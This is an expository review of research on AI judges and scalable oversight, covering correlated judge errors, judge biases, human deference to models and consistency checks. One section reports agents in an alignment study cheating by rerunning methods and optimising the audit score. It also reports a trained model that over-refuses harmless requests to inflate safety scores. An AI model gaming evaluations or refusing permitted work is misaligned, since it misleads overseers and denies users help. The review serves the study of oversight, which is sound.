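People usually put models from several companies on a panel because they expect the models to make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two public leaderboards. On the first, 71 models answered the same 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if each had picked a wrong option at random. On the second, which covered 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

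The random baseline makes the overlap look somewhat more worrying than it is, because exam writers deliberately include tempting wrong answers, and two people who had never met might choose the same one. But this does not explain why some pairs of models shared more errors than others. Overlap was higher between models from the same company or with the same architecture, and between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

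Kim and colleagues then used one model as a judge, treating its answers as the answer key. The judge overrated models weaker than itself because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It also underrated stronger models, because it marked their right answers wrong on questions it had got wrong itself. Underrating stronger models is a particular problem for scalable oversight, where the overseen system is supposed to be stronger than its overseer.

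Raw agreement is a poor measure of similarity because accurate models agree often anyway. If two models are each right 90 per cent of the time and err independently, both will be right or both wrong on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 per cent of questions. A standard correction takes the agreement beyond this level as a share of the most there could be:

(observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

If the two models match on 91 per cent of questions, the result is (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.5. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) refined this measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and using the probabilities each model assigns to the options.

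Goel and colleagues found that all nine judges they tested gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after allowing for the models' real accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked a small Qwen model 71 per cent correct and a larger Llama model 67 per cent correct, although the Llama model scored ten points higher on the multiple-choice version of the test. They also found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. In weak-to-strong training, the student gained more when it differed more from its supervisor.

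What does this overlap cost a panel? If k judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, their votes carry roughly as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent votes. For Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine votes were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. No number of further judges with the same correlation could raise this above 1/0.391, about 2.6.

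All nine judges were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When unanimous, the panel was right 90.9 per cent of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same individual accuracy would have been right 99.99 per cent of the time. Kohli also tried more sophisticated ways of combining the votes, including Dawid and Skene's method, but they closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the panel and an independent one, even when Kohli gave them the correct labels.

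Kohli marked judges against the majority view of 100 people, on items that ranged from clear to hotly disputed. On a disputed item, a judge marked wrong may have given a defensible minority answer. But differences in how much people disagreed explained only about 7 per cent of the shortfall on the main dataset, and the figure was also about two votes on a benchmark of preferences between chatbot replies.

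Newer, more accurate models do not seem to solve the problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of replies for which the better one was known. Each judge was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the formula, their three votes are worth about 1.4 independent votes. The researchers also made ten judges by prompting each of five small open models in two ways. These judges were much less accurate, but their errors had a correlation of only 0.21, so their ten votes were worth about 3.5 independent ones. Among the six strongest models in the study, errors were about as correlated between judges from different companies as between judges from the same company.

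Less correlated judges make agreement more informative, but they can still make the final verdict worse, so a developer should not necessarily prefer the ten weak judges. The number of effective votes measures how much the judges' votes repeat one another, not how accurate they are. When Hossain and colleagues combined all six strong models with five weak ones, the panel had 3.8 effective votes and its majority was right 91.5 per cent of the time. The three strong models from different companies were right 93.3 per cent of the time.

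Asking one model repeatedly is the easiest way to assemble a panel, but the least useful. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, sampled several verdicts from the same model on each item. The errors correlated at 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen models and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax models. For the smallest Qwen model, going from one vote to five raised accuracy from 46.3 to 48.2 per cent. Majority votes from panels of different models were also less accurate than they would have been if the models' errors were independent.

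Judges with different designs can still make the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) studied Jev, a model that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no reasoning. They compared its 84 most confident mistakes, on tasks such as grading essays and dialogue, with the verdicts of three ordinary language models on the same items. Of the 252 verdicts, 96.0 per cent repeated Jev's mistake, whereas 50.3 per cent would be expected to if the errors were independent. For a second model of Jev's type, the figures were 86.5 and 47.9 per cent. On all seven sets of tasks that used graded scales, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels.

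Some of these mistakes are debatable, because among items rated by several people, most of Jev's confident errors fell on those where the raters disagreed. The essays suggest another reason for the overlap. Human raters gave 36 per cent of their marks in the top two levels, while neither Jev nor any of the three language models gave more than about 4 per cent. Rao and Callison-Burch suspect, but have not tested, that the raters followed conventions missing from the instructions the models read. If so, the judges may have agreed because they all used the same incomplete rubric, and a new judge given that rubric could well agree too.

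Forecasts let us check agreement between models against objective answers. In Spiro's *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google estimated the probability of 568 events. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and Spiro concludes that the three work as a single oracle with some noise. This conclusion is too strong, because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0, and both models in a pair face the same outcome. If two forecasters said 50 per cent every time, their errors would have a correlation of exactly 1 even if they shared no mistaken belief. All three models also overestimated how often the answer would be yes, which is better evidence of a common bias.

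Measuring each of these correlations required known answers. Hossain and colleagues recommend keeping a small set of trusted examples, measuring the judges' shared mistakes on it, and allowing for them when counting votes elsewhere. This is good advice for a company that judges millions of chatbot replies and can pay experts to label a few hundred. For work that nobody can check, the company would have to assume that the judges share about as many mistakes as they do on the trusted examples. If models make more similar errors as they improve, the judges could share more mistakes than the company assumed, and it would trust their agreement too much.

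### What disagreement can prove

If two judges disagree about whether a proof is valid, we can conclude only that one of them is wrong, but that conclusion holds whether or not the judges are independent.

*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) uses disagreement between judges to build an alarm that needs no answer key. The user sets a minimum accuracy, and the alarm goes off if the judges disagree too much for all of them to meet it. Suppose two judges disagree on 30 of 100 proofs. At least one is wrong on each of those 30, so together they have made at least 30 mistakes, and one of them has made at least 15. If the user requires 90 per cent accuracy, the alarm goes off, because two judges who met that standard could disagree on at most 20 proofs.

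The alarm cannot identify which judge is at fault. It also cannot show that any judge is reliable, since judges who agree on every proof might still be wrong about all of them.

When judges make the same mistakes, their disagreement reveals less of their error. In the worked example, judges 2 and 3 disagree on 38 per cent of proofs when their errors are independent, so at least one of them must be wrong on at least 19 per cent. When they share a blind spot, they disagree on only 30.4 per cent, which lowers this minimum to 15.2 per cent. The minimum is still valid, but it has fallen even though the judges' actual error rates have risen to 36 and 44 per cent.

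With more than two possible verdicts, the calculation has to cover every possible mix of correct verdicts in the answer key. Corrada-Emmanuel illustrates this with two graders who compared 25 pairs of chatbot replies and called each one a win for the first reply, a win for the second, or a tie. The paper reports that their votes prove at least one grader was less than 50 per cent accurate on some type of answer. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (2025), also by Corrada-Emmanuel, puts the threshold for the same example at about 46 per cent.

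The published votes do not prove that either grader was less than 50 per cent accurate on any type of answer. They are consistent with an answer key of 5 wins for the first reply, 15 for the second and 5 ties, which would make both graders at least 60 per cent accurate on every type. An alarm set at 50 per cent should therefore not have gone off. According to the human experts' votes, however, both graders did fall below 50 per cent on one type, so a correctly calculated alarm would have missed two poor graders. The principle still holds despite the miscalculation, but the example shows how much bad judging an alarm can miss.

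Corrada-Emmanuel also points out that the answer key may be wrong, or there may be no correct key. On a fuzzy task, two competent experts can disagree because they apply different standards, and the alarm would go off even though neither has made a mistake by their own standard.

### Experts who can only rule answers out

Some experts cannot find the right answer but can confidently reject a wrong one. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but still be sure it is not heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate an AI system's accuracy from such rejections.

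Suppose each question has K possible answers, and for each question an expert has ruled out one wrong answer. Let q be the share of questions on which the AI system picks the answer that the expert ruled out. If the expert was equally likely to have ruled out any of the K − 1 wrong answers, a system that answers wrongly will hit the excluded one with probability 1/(K − 1). So q equals the system's error rate divided by K − 1, and

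accuracy = 1 − (K − 1)q

If each question has four possible answers and one has been ruled out, a system that picks the ruled-out answer on 5 per cent of questions has an estimated accuracy of 1 − 3 × 0.05 = 85 per cent. This estimate doesn't require knowing the right answer to any of the questions.

The estimate depends heavily on how the experts choose which answers to exclude. If they can reject whichever is easiest, they will tend to pick absurd answers that the AI system would never give. In the extreme case q is zero, and the formula yields perfect accuracy even for a system that often gives plausible wrong answers. Yin and colleagues prevent this by assigning each question to a specialist at random and asking only whether the answer lies in that specialist's field. If the specialist says no, that excludes a randomly chosen wrong answer. A "yes" identifies the right answer, so the researchers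 move the question to a separate set with ordinary labels.

Each rejection gives less information than a correct answer. To match the precision of n fully labelled questions, an evaluator needs (1 + (K − 2)/A) × n rejections, where K is the number of possible answers to each question and A is the system's accuracy. With four possible answers and an accuracy of 85 per cent, that is about 3.4 rejections for each labelled question. Using rejections may be worthwhile when they are plentiful and no single expert can answer the questions.

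The method has two larger restrictions. First, the specialists' rejections have to be right, so a false belief shared by all the cardiologists would distort the estimate. Second, someone has to divide the possible answers into a fixed list with a competent specialist for each. Yin and colleagues did this with existing benchmarks, including some in medicine and finance, but an assessment of whether a new model is safe does not come with a fixed list of answers.

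### How separate are the checks in an alignment study?

Researchers often rely on agreement between several tests when they cannot directly observe whether a model has improved. The August 2026 study from Anthropic's fellows programme, in which AI agents trained bad behaviours such as deception out of other models, is a good example because it describes its checks in detail. Chen and colleagues used three checks: scores on a small set of benchmarks that the agents tried to improve on, scores on a benchmark that the agents never saw, and an automated audit that put the trained model through conversations of up to five turns.

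The checks mostly agreed. Besides the gains on the held-out benchmark, the methods chosen for auditing did better than the untrained model on almost every behaviour and conversation length. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones the agents had used.

The held-out benchmark adds more evidence for some behaviours than for others. For hallucination it was a different dataset, and for prompt injection it tested models that use tools, which the other benchmarks did not. For power seeking it was other games from a benchmark that the agents were already optimising, and for privacy it was another part of an existing benchmark. If either of these last two benchmarks scores answers badly, its held-out part probably does too.

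Chen and colleagues also used the held-out benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to audit and to try on larger models. They acknowledge that this makes the benchmark a validation set for that choice and leaves the audit as the real test. In a later trial on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, the agents optimised the audit score, so the audit could not independently confirm the good result there the way it had for the smaller models.

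Of the three checks in the main experiment, the audit was the most independent. Nobody selected methods by their audit scores, and the auditor invented new situations instead of reusing the benchmarks' questions. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both the auditor, which tries to provoke the bad behaviour, and the judge, which scores the conversation. If that model uses too narrow a definition of deception, it may neither create the situations that would reveal other kinds nor recognise those kinds when they occur. The auditor was also instructed to provoke the behaviour that the benchmarks measure, so the audits would probably miss any form of deception that the benchmarks leave out.

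Other parts of the study depended on closely related models. Claude Opus 4.8 invented the training methods, and another copy decided whether the methods' code followed the rules. After the runs, Claude Sonnet 5 searched the agents' records for cheating and Opus 4.8 reviewed the suspicious ones. They confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, mostly agents rerunning the same method in the hope of a luckier score. That figure leaves out any cheating these models would not recognise. Using another company's model as a monitor might help less than expected, given what Hossain and colleagues found. Human ratings of a random sample of audits and records would be more useful, because the researchers could see how often and about what people disagree with the models.

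Still, the audit sometimes contradicts the benchmarks, so its agreement with them is real evidence. One of the lowest-ranked methods for reducing deception slightly improved the benchmark scores, but the trained model scored as more deceptive than the untrained one on the audit, at 8.1 against 7.5 on a scale where lower is safer. When the researchers pushed the agents to find more original methods, the benchmark scores were at least as good as before, while the audit results became much better for power seeking and worse for sycophancy.

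The clearest example of misleading agreement comes from a week-long run in which agents tried to reduce ten kinds of unsafe behaviour in one 32-billion-parameter model. One submission scored 48.0 overall, compared with 21.6 for the eventual winner, and beat the winner on nine of the ten behaviours. But the model had also started to refuse harmless requests, and a model that refuses more will look safer on many measures at once. The researchers rejected the submission because they had expected this problem and had set up a separate test for excessive refusal before the run began.

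## How can we tell that verdicts track correctness and not something else?

An overseer's verdicts can track something that tends to accompany correctness, just as a model's safety scores can track how often it refuses. A judge who approves the Hilbert proof may have been swayed by a persuasive debater, fluent writing or the length of the argument. The judge may also have already believed the theorem, or may be deferring to a model that has solved many other problems. When choosing between two answers, a judge may favour whichever comes first.

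Each of these is a rival explanation for the approval. Agreement between judges can't rule it out if they share the same weakness, so we need discriminant evidence, meaning evidence that verdicts track correctness and not something else.

### Campbell and Fiske's matrix

In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike noticed that ratings of teachers' intelligence correlated at 0.63 with ratings of their voices. He thought this was far too high and attributed it to a halo effect, in which a general impression of someone influences every rating. But the correlation alone can't prove this, since intelligent teachers might really have better voices.

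Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, showed how to separate the two explanations. Every test combines a trait with a method of measuring it, and the scores can reflect either. They therefore measure at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and put all the correlations in one table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. A valid measure should meet four requirements:

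1. Measures of the same trait by different methods correlate clearly above zero, and strongly enough to be worth pursuing.
2. This correlation is higher than the correlations between different traits measured by different methods.
3. It is also higher than the correlations between different traits measured by the same method.
4. The traits are related to one another in the same pattern, whichever methods the researchers use.

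Meeting the first requirement gives convergent evidence, and meeting the other three gives discriminant evidence.

Campbell and Fiske collected about a dozen matrices from earlier research and concluded that the requirements, "as a set, are rarely met". In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, not far below the reliability of the ratings (0.82 and 0.80), but the courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. Only one of the study's eight measures met the second requirement. When naval officers and their subordinates rated the officers' leadership, one of the 11 variables met the second requirement and none met the third.

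The best results came from personality ratings of trainee clinical psychologists by the trainees themselves, their teammates and the assessment staff. For 13 of the 22 traits, the same-trait correlations exceeded the comparison values far more often than expected by chance, whichever two groups of raters were compared. But no trait's correlations exceeded all of their comparison values. Campbell and Fiske say they did not deliberately pick bad examples, but they did not search the literature exhaustively, so these cases can't be used to estimate a failure rate.

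Their approach depends on the methods being different. They treat reliability and validity as two ends of a scale, where reliability is agreement between very similar methods and validity is agreement between very different ones. Agreement among five verdicts from one model is close to the reliability end, and so is agreement among several models whose errors are strongly correlated.

### A worked example for oversight

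Suppose judges rate 200 answers for correctness and persuasiveness, once after a debate and once in an assisted review, where a person reads the answer alongside a model's critique. The figures below are invented. Those in brackets are reliabilities, which show how closely the ratings would match if they were repeated.

| | Correctness, debate | Persuasiveness, debate | Correctness, review | Persuasiveness, review |
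|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, debate | (0.81) | | | |
| Persuasiveness, debate | 0.70 | (0.81) | | |
| Correctness, review | 0.45 | 0.42 | (0.64) | |
| Persuasiveness, review | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | (0.64) |

The two methods' correctness scores correlate at 0.45, which meets the first requirement and would look like good convergent evidence if reported alone. It only just meets the second, because correctness under one method correlates at 0.40 and 0.42 with persuasiveness under the other. With 200 answers, chance could easily produce a gap that small.

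The third requirement fails because a debate judge's correctness rating predicts the same judge's persuasiveness rating (a correlation of 0.70) much better than it predicts a reviewer's correctness rating (0.45). The correlation between correctness and persuasiveness falls from 0.70 to about 0.40 when the ratings come from different methods, which suggests that debate itself raises the correlation. The fourth requirement compares patterns of correlations between traits, so testing it takes at least three traits, since two traits have only one correlation between them.

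Noise in the ratings could distort these comparisons. A standard correction divides each correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. The agreement on correctness becomes 0.45 / √(0.81 × 0.64) = 0.63, and the correlation within debate becomes 0.70 / 0.81 = 0.86, so the method still fails. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (Marsh and colleagues, 2026) builds a correction for measurement error into the matrix itself and adds a formal statistical test for each requirement. Campbell and Fiske relied on inspecting the table instead.

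Failing the third requirement doesn't prove that the judges confuse persuasiveness with correctness. Supporters of debate hope that true answers are easier to defend, so they would expect some correlation between the two. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that model judges' scores for different qualities of the same essays were highly correlated, but mostly because good essays tend to be good in several ways, rather than because of a halo effect, in which a judge's impression of one quality affects its scores for others. After allowing for this, the typical model judge showed less halo than the human raters on two sets of essays.

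Campbell and Fiske recommend including traits that should be independent of each other. Only an experimenter with an answer key could choose answers so that the persuasive ones are wrong as often as the unpersuasive ones. A correlation of 0.70 between verdicts and persuasiveness would then be strong evidence that the verdicts track persuasiveness.

### Editing the answer

Experimenters can edit an answer in a way that doesn't affect its correctness and check whether the verdict changes. They don't need to know whether the original answer was right, so the test also works on tasks whose answers can't be checked. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) also requires the verdict to change when an edit does affect correctness.

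A verdict may also change by chance, because many models give different verdicts on the same prompt. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, separate chance from bias by sending each original prompt twice. They then calculate

excess = (share of verdicts unchanged on repetition) − (share unchanged after the edit)

Suppose a judge repeats 91 per cent of its verdicts when it sees the same comparisons again, but only 85 per cent when the two answers swap places. The estimated effect of answer order is the 6-point difference. Attributing all 15 per cent of the changed verdicts to the swap would make a judge that is merely inconsistent look biased towards one position.

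One study tested seven language models and eight decision models, which, like Jev, return probabilities without written reasoning. Swapping the answers' positions produced an excess of 37 and 21 points in the two older language models, but at most 6 in the five from 2026. All eight decision models had a position bias. Telling the judge that most people preferred the worse answer biased five of the decision models but none of the 2026 language models.

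GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding, but all five newer language models marked down a better answer when it was padded. A test that pads only the worse answer would miss this bias, because the judge would appear to be choosing well. Similarly, adding an invented citation to the worse answer raised the typical decision model's accuracy from 66 to 81 per cent, while adding one to the better answer lowered it to 41 per cent, because the models avoided the citation in both cases. Experimenters should therefore test each cue on each answer in turn, but they need an answer key to know which of the two resulting errors is doing harm.

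Such tests can mislead if an edit changes more than the feature being tested. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical decision model's accuracy from 99 to 42 per cent, the largest effect in the study. But both answers in each pair were correct and differed mainly in clarity, which an emotional rewrite may also reduce. Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the effect is due to tone.

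Persuasiveness is harder to edit in isolation, but *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) comes close by adding an explanation to an answer without changing the answer. Across 14 judges, adding a plausible explanation to a wrong answer lowered the rejection rate by about 13 percentage points. Explanations written to persuade had no more effect than ordinary ones. Judges accepted 36 to 39 per cent of the answers they had called "definitely incorrect" when a plausible explanation was added, compared with 10 per cent when the added text didn't support the answer, so most of the effect came from the explanation's content. Two of the newer models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, instead rejected more wrong answers when they saw an explanation. These results don't cover models trained to persuade their evaluators, which might be more effective than a model merely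 asked to be persuasive.

### When a verdict should change and doesn't

Edits that do affect correctness are hard to interpret for a different reason. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) examines judges that assess reasoning about images. A common test changes the image so that a false claim in the text becomes true. If the verdict stays the same, the judge may have looked at the image and missed the change, but the tester concludes that it relied on the text alone.

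A second test leaves the image unchanged and compares sound reasoning with a copy that contains one visual error. A judge that ignored the image would prefer the sound version at most half the time. In six of the 36 combinations of nine judges and four datasets, the judge scored below 0.20 on the first test, where 0 means no response to the image, but passed the second. An auditor using only the first test would have wrongly discarded the judge in those six cases.

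In the most striking case, Llama-3.2-Vision scored 0.00 on the first test and found every error on the second. That result comes from only 22 items, and Khanbayov and Kurban report that turning the judges' scores into yes-or-no verdicts hid changes in the scores on this dataset. The threshold for those verdicts may therefore explain the zero better than poor perception does, but either way the judge was using the image. Similarly, if a debate judge's verdict stays the same after someone changes a crucial lemma, developers should check whether the judge can follow the lemma before concluding that it ignores the mathematics.

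### Deferring to a model assumed to be competent

A reviewer who always accepts the model's answer is as accurate as the model. Suppose the model is right on 75 per cent of questions. One reviewer accepts every answer and scores 75 per cent. Another accepts 80 per cent of the right answers and rejects 60 per cent of the wrong ones, which also gives 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 75 per cent. Overall accuracy doesn't distinguish the two reviewers, even though only the second one's verdicts depend on whether the answer is right.

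In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the recorded conversations from Bowman and colleagues' sandwiching study and suspect that deference explains part of its result. On the MMLU exam questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before a correct answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and they were most accurate when they sent none. They may have answered the questions they knew and otherwise accepted what the model said, but the pattern could also arise because hard questions lead to longer conversations.

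A rough calculation suggests that the strategy could explain the whole gain on MMLU without any cross-examination. People working alone got 57.2 per cent of these four-option questions right. If they knew some answers and guessed the rest, they knew about 43 per cent. If they then used the model's answers instead of guessing, the model had to be right on only 57 per cent of the remaining questions for them to reach the 75.4 per cent they scored with it. The model was right on 65.6 per cent of all the questions. As models improve, people will know fewer answers that the model doesn't, and the gain will disappear.

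The strategy can't explain the improvement on the QuALITY reading questions, because participants had no time to read the stories and so had few answers of their own. Recchia and colleagues also found no link between accuracy and conversation length on these questions. The QuALITY result is therefore better evidence that people were evaluating what the model told them.

Recchia and colleagues then ran experiments in which prior knowledge would help less, using two-option questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. The model was right 75 per cent of the time. In a preliminary study, 192 people discussed four questions each with a model. They got 69 per cent right, or 73 per cent if they first read the model's arguments for both answers. Neither group did better than they would have by always accepting the model's answer. The longer version of the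 paper, by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), adds an exploratory finding that reading both arguments made people more accurate when the model was wrong, which is when oversight is needed.

In the main study, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks. They saw GPT-4's answer to each question, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. They were told only that such answers were correct most of the time. Half also received a list of things to check, written by GPT-4. Accuracy was 73 per cent with the list and 74 per cent without it, about the same as if they had accepted every answer.

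Doing the research also made people more confident in the model's answers, even the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. Several participants said they had found nothing to contradict the model. That would justify some extra confidence if their searches had been likely to reveal a mistake, but often they weren't. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought that only 39 per cent of its suggested checks would lead a non-expert towards the right answer. People did move less towards wrong answers than towards right ones, so they were not accepting everything blindly.

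Recchia and colleagues recommend comparing every oversight method with simply deferring to the model's answer. They knew of no published test in which a frontier model chose which answer to defend and human judges did better than they would have by deferring. The experiments covered only simple methods and older models, so they provide little evidence about a full debate. When a task's answers can't be checked, developers can't calculate how accurate deference would be, but they can have overseers record a verdict before seeing the model's answer and count how often the overseers change their verdicts afterward.

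### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

The three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew contained a known sign error. A judge who rejected them for their clumsy notation would have been right all three times, but we would have no reason to trust that judge on the next manuscript.

To test for this, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) assembled *FindTheFlaws*, a collection of solutions in medicine, mathematics, programming and other subjects, with the errors marked by experts. They asked eight models whether each solution was flawed and, if so, what was wrong. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling sound solutions from flawed ones, but worse at identifying the flaw. In mathematics, the best model identified the right error in 87 per cent of flawed solutions, so models do sometimes reject flawed solutions for the right reason.

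The hardest cases were arguments that correctly stated whether a computer program worked but gave a faulty explanation of why. The best model identified the flaw in these arguments 40 per cent of the time, compared with a human baseline of 26 per cent. Models and people both tended to miss mistakes when an argument's conclusion was right. Some apparent failures may be disagreements about how to describe an error, because experts often disagreed and a Claude model decided whether two descriptions matched.

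Debate judges can also be right by luck. In experiments by Elasky and colleagues, the strong judges worked through the problem before nearly every correct verdict. With the weakest pairing of models, reviewers classed 30 to 75 per cent of the judge's correct rejections as lucky, because the judge had not done the work to justify them. Some judges repeated a debater's claim as if they had checked it, or accepted whatever both debaters agreed on.

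Verdicts can also track people's prior beliefs rather than correctness. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), participants read a model's reasoning about moral questions, some of it containing planted errors. Their trust depended more on whether they agreed with the model's verdict than on whether they noticed the errors. When the model's verdict was wrong by the benchmark's standard, they also reported more errors in reasoning that had none. They were worst at noticing omissions, which is worrying for safety assessments, where the main fault may be a missing test.

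One remedy is to credit a judge only when it gives the right reason for its verdict. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tests whether judges detect that an answer relies on a document that a newer one has replaced. A judge gets credit only if it names the older document and states that it is out of date, not if it complains vaguely about the content.

Developers could sometimes use this rule without a full answer key. An expert with no time to read a 62-page proof may still be able to check a claim that one line has the wrong sign. This helps only with rejections, because a judge who approves a proof points to no particular flaw, and the expert would have to check everything the judge claims to have checked.

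### Does a safety benchmark measure one thing?

Researchers can also look for rival explanations of a safety score. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, examined whether HELM Safety, a widely used set of benchmarks, measures a single tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Four of its datasets seemed to target this tendency. On three, nearly every model passed nearly every item, so scores barely differed between models. Only HarmBench, with results for 81 models on 398 usable items, had scores that varied enough to study.

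They used item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of each item and the ability of each model together. In its basic form, the probability that a model passes an item is

σ(a(θ − b))

where θ is the model's tendency to refuse, b is the item's difficulty, a is how sharply the item separates models, and σ converts the result into a probability. A model whose θ equals b has an even chance of passing. If HarmBench measures only harmful refusal, one θ per model should be enough to predict its results.

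Stewart and colleagues predicted held-back results less accurately with a single θ than with separate values for direct requests, requests set in a longer context and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. The best version with a single θ had a log-loss of 0.322, compared with 0.258 for the version with separate values (lower is better). Models' tendencies on direct and contextual requests correlated at 0.785, but their tendencies on direct and copyright requests correlated at only 0.451. Whether a model reproduces a copyrighted text probably depends largely on whether it memorised the text in training. Separating direct from contextual requests still improved prediction slightly after the researchers removed the copyright items.

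They also compared OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same estimated tendency to refuse. The two companies' models passed at different rates on 13 items, but only one such item remained when the researchers matched models separately for each type of request. Mixing several tendencies into one score may therefore have created most of the apparent differences. But the matching used the same items it was meant to test, so it could also have hidden real differences. The comparison also included only 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models.

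Someone choosing a model should read the three scores separately. But in Campbell and Fiske's terms, the audit covers several traits with only one method. The same two language models graded every response, so a bias they share could affect all three scores without showing up in the analysis.

### Rivals that nobody has thought of

Campbell and Fiske point out that nobody can show that a trait is distinct from all others. Researchers can easily show that social poise differs from an interest in art, but they should also check that it differs from leadership, and there is always another trait to try. Similarly, a judge that passes tests for length, position and tone may still respond to a cue that nobody has tested. This is a greater worry with AI overseers than with people, because we have less experience of what influences AI overseers.

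Stewart and colleagues' analysis partly avoids this problem. Before naming any types of request, they had the statistical model estimate extra dimensions from the data alone, and it predicted much better with two or more. Developers could use the same method on an overseer's verdicts to learn that something besides correctness was affecting them, even if they couldn't identify what it was.

However, this only reveals a rival to correctness that affects some items differently from others. If a judge rewards plausibility instead of correctness on every item, its verdicts may still fit a single dimension.

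## What should a valid oversight method predict?

A judge that rewards plausibility on every item will look consistent, so developers need additional ways to detect the problem. One is to predict how a good overseer's verdicts should behave, then check whether the judge's verdicts match. In Cronbach and Meehl's terms, these predictions form part of a nomological network for oversight, and some can be tested without an answer key.

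Suppose a judge reports how likely it thinks the Hilbert proof is to be valid. Whether or not the proof is valid, we can expect four things of a good judge:

1. Its probabilities obey logic. If it gives the proof an 80 per cent chance of being valid, it gives it a 20 per cent chance of being invalid.
2. Its verdict stays put when someone changes the wording but not the content.
3. Its opinion of the proof doesn't improve when someone inserts a flaw, and a worse flaw never does less damage than a milder one.
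4. Its verdict settles as it gets more time, and moves closer to the verdicts of other skilled judges.

Failing one of these usually means that something is wrong with the verdicts, but passing is much less informative because an overseer can be consistently wrong.

### Verdicts that contradict each other

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed this approach for models whose individual decisions nobody can grade. Each check uses related questions whose correct answers must satisfy a known constraint. If Argentina has a 50 per cent chance of winning the World Cup, for example, it must have at least a 50 per cent chance of surviving the group stage. A model that gives a lower figure for the group stage has made a mistake, though the check can't show which forecast is wrong.

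The size of the contradiction puts a lower limit on the error. Suppose a judge assigns probability 0.7 to a proof being valid and 0.5 to it being invalid. If the correct probability of validity is p, the two errors are |0.7 − p| and |0.5 − (1 − p)|. These add up to at least 0.2 whatever p is, so at least one of the judge's figures is off by at least 0.1. If the judge had assigned 0.7 and 0.3, the check would have found no contradiction, even if the proof was clearly invalid.

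Chess programs play far better than people, and nobody can reliably grade their evaluations of single positions. But the rules of chess provide checks that a beginner can apply. On a board without pawns or castling, rotating a position doesn't change its value. Fluri and colleagues tested the program Leela Chess Zero, which rates positions from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win), on 200,000 such boards. Its ratings of equivalent positions differed by more than 0.25 in 0.6 per cent of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09 per cent. A targeted search for failures found up to nine times more large ones than random sampling did, so finding none in a random sample is weak evidence that a strong model has no such faults.

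They also asked GPT-4 to forecast events. Its probabilities for an event and its opposite should have added up to 1, but the total was off by more than 0.2 in 10.9 per cent of cases. Prompting it to consider both questions together cut this to 2.9 per cent. But strong disagreements between paraphrases of one question rose from 12.5 to 17.3 per cent, and strong violations of Bayes' rule, which links conditional probabilities, rose from 58.8 to 68.6 per cent. GPT-4 is an old model and its failure rates matter little now, but the side effect suggests that training an overseer to pass one check may not help it pass others, and could make it worse at them.

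### Does consistency go with accuracy?

To find out, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, ran ten kinds of check on forecasts whose outcomes they knew. They scored each contradiction by treating the forecaster's probabilities as betting prices and calculating the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against them. If a forecaster gives an event probability a and its opposite probability b, the score is

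−2 log(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 give about 0.01, while probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 give about 0.06. Both pairs add up to a total that is 0.1 away from 1, but a gap of that size matters more when one of the events is judged very unlikely.

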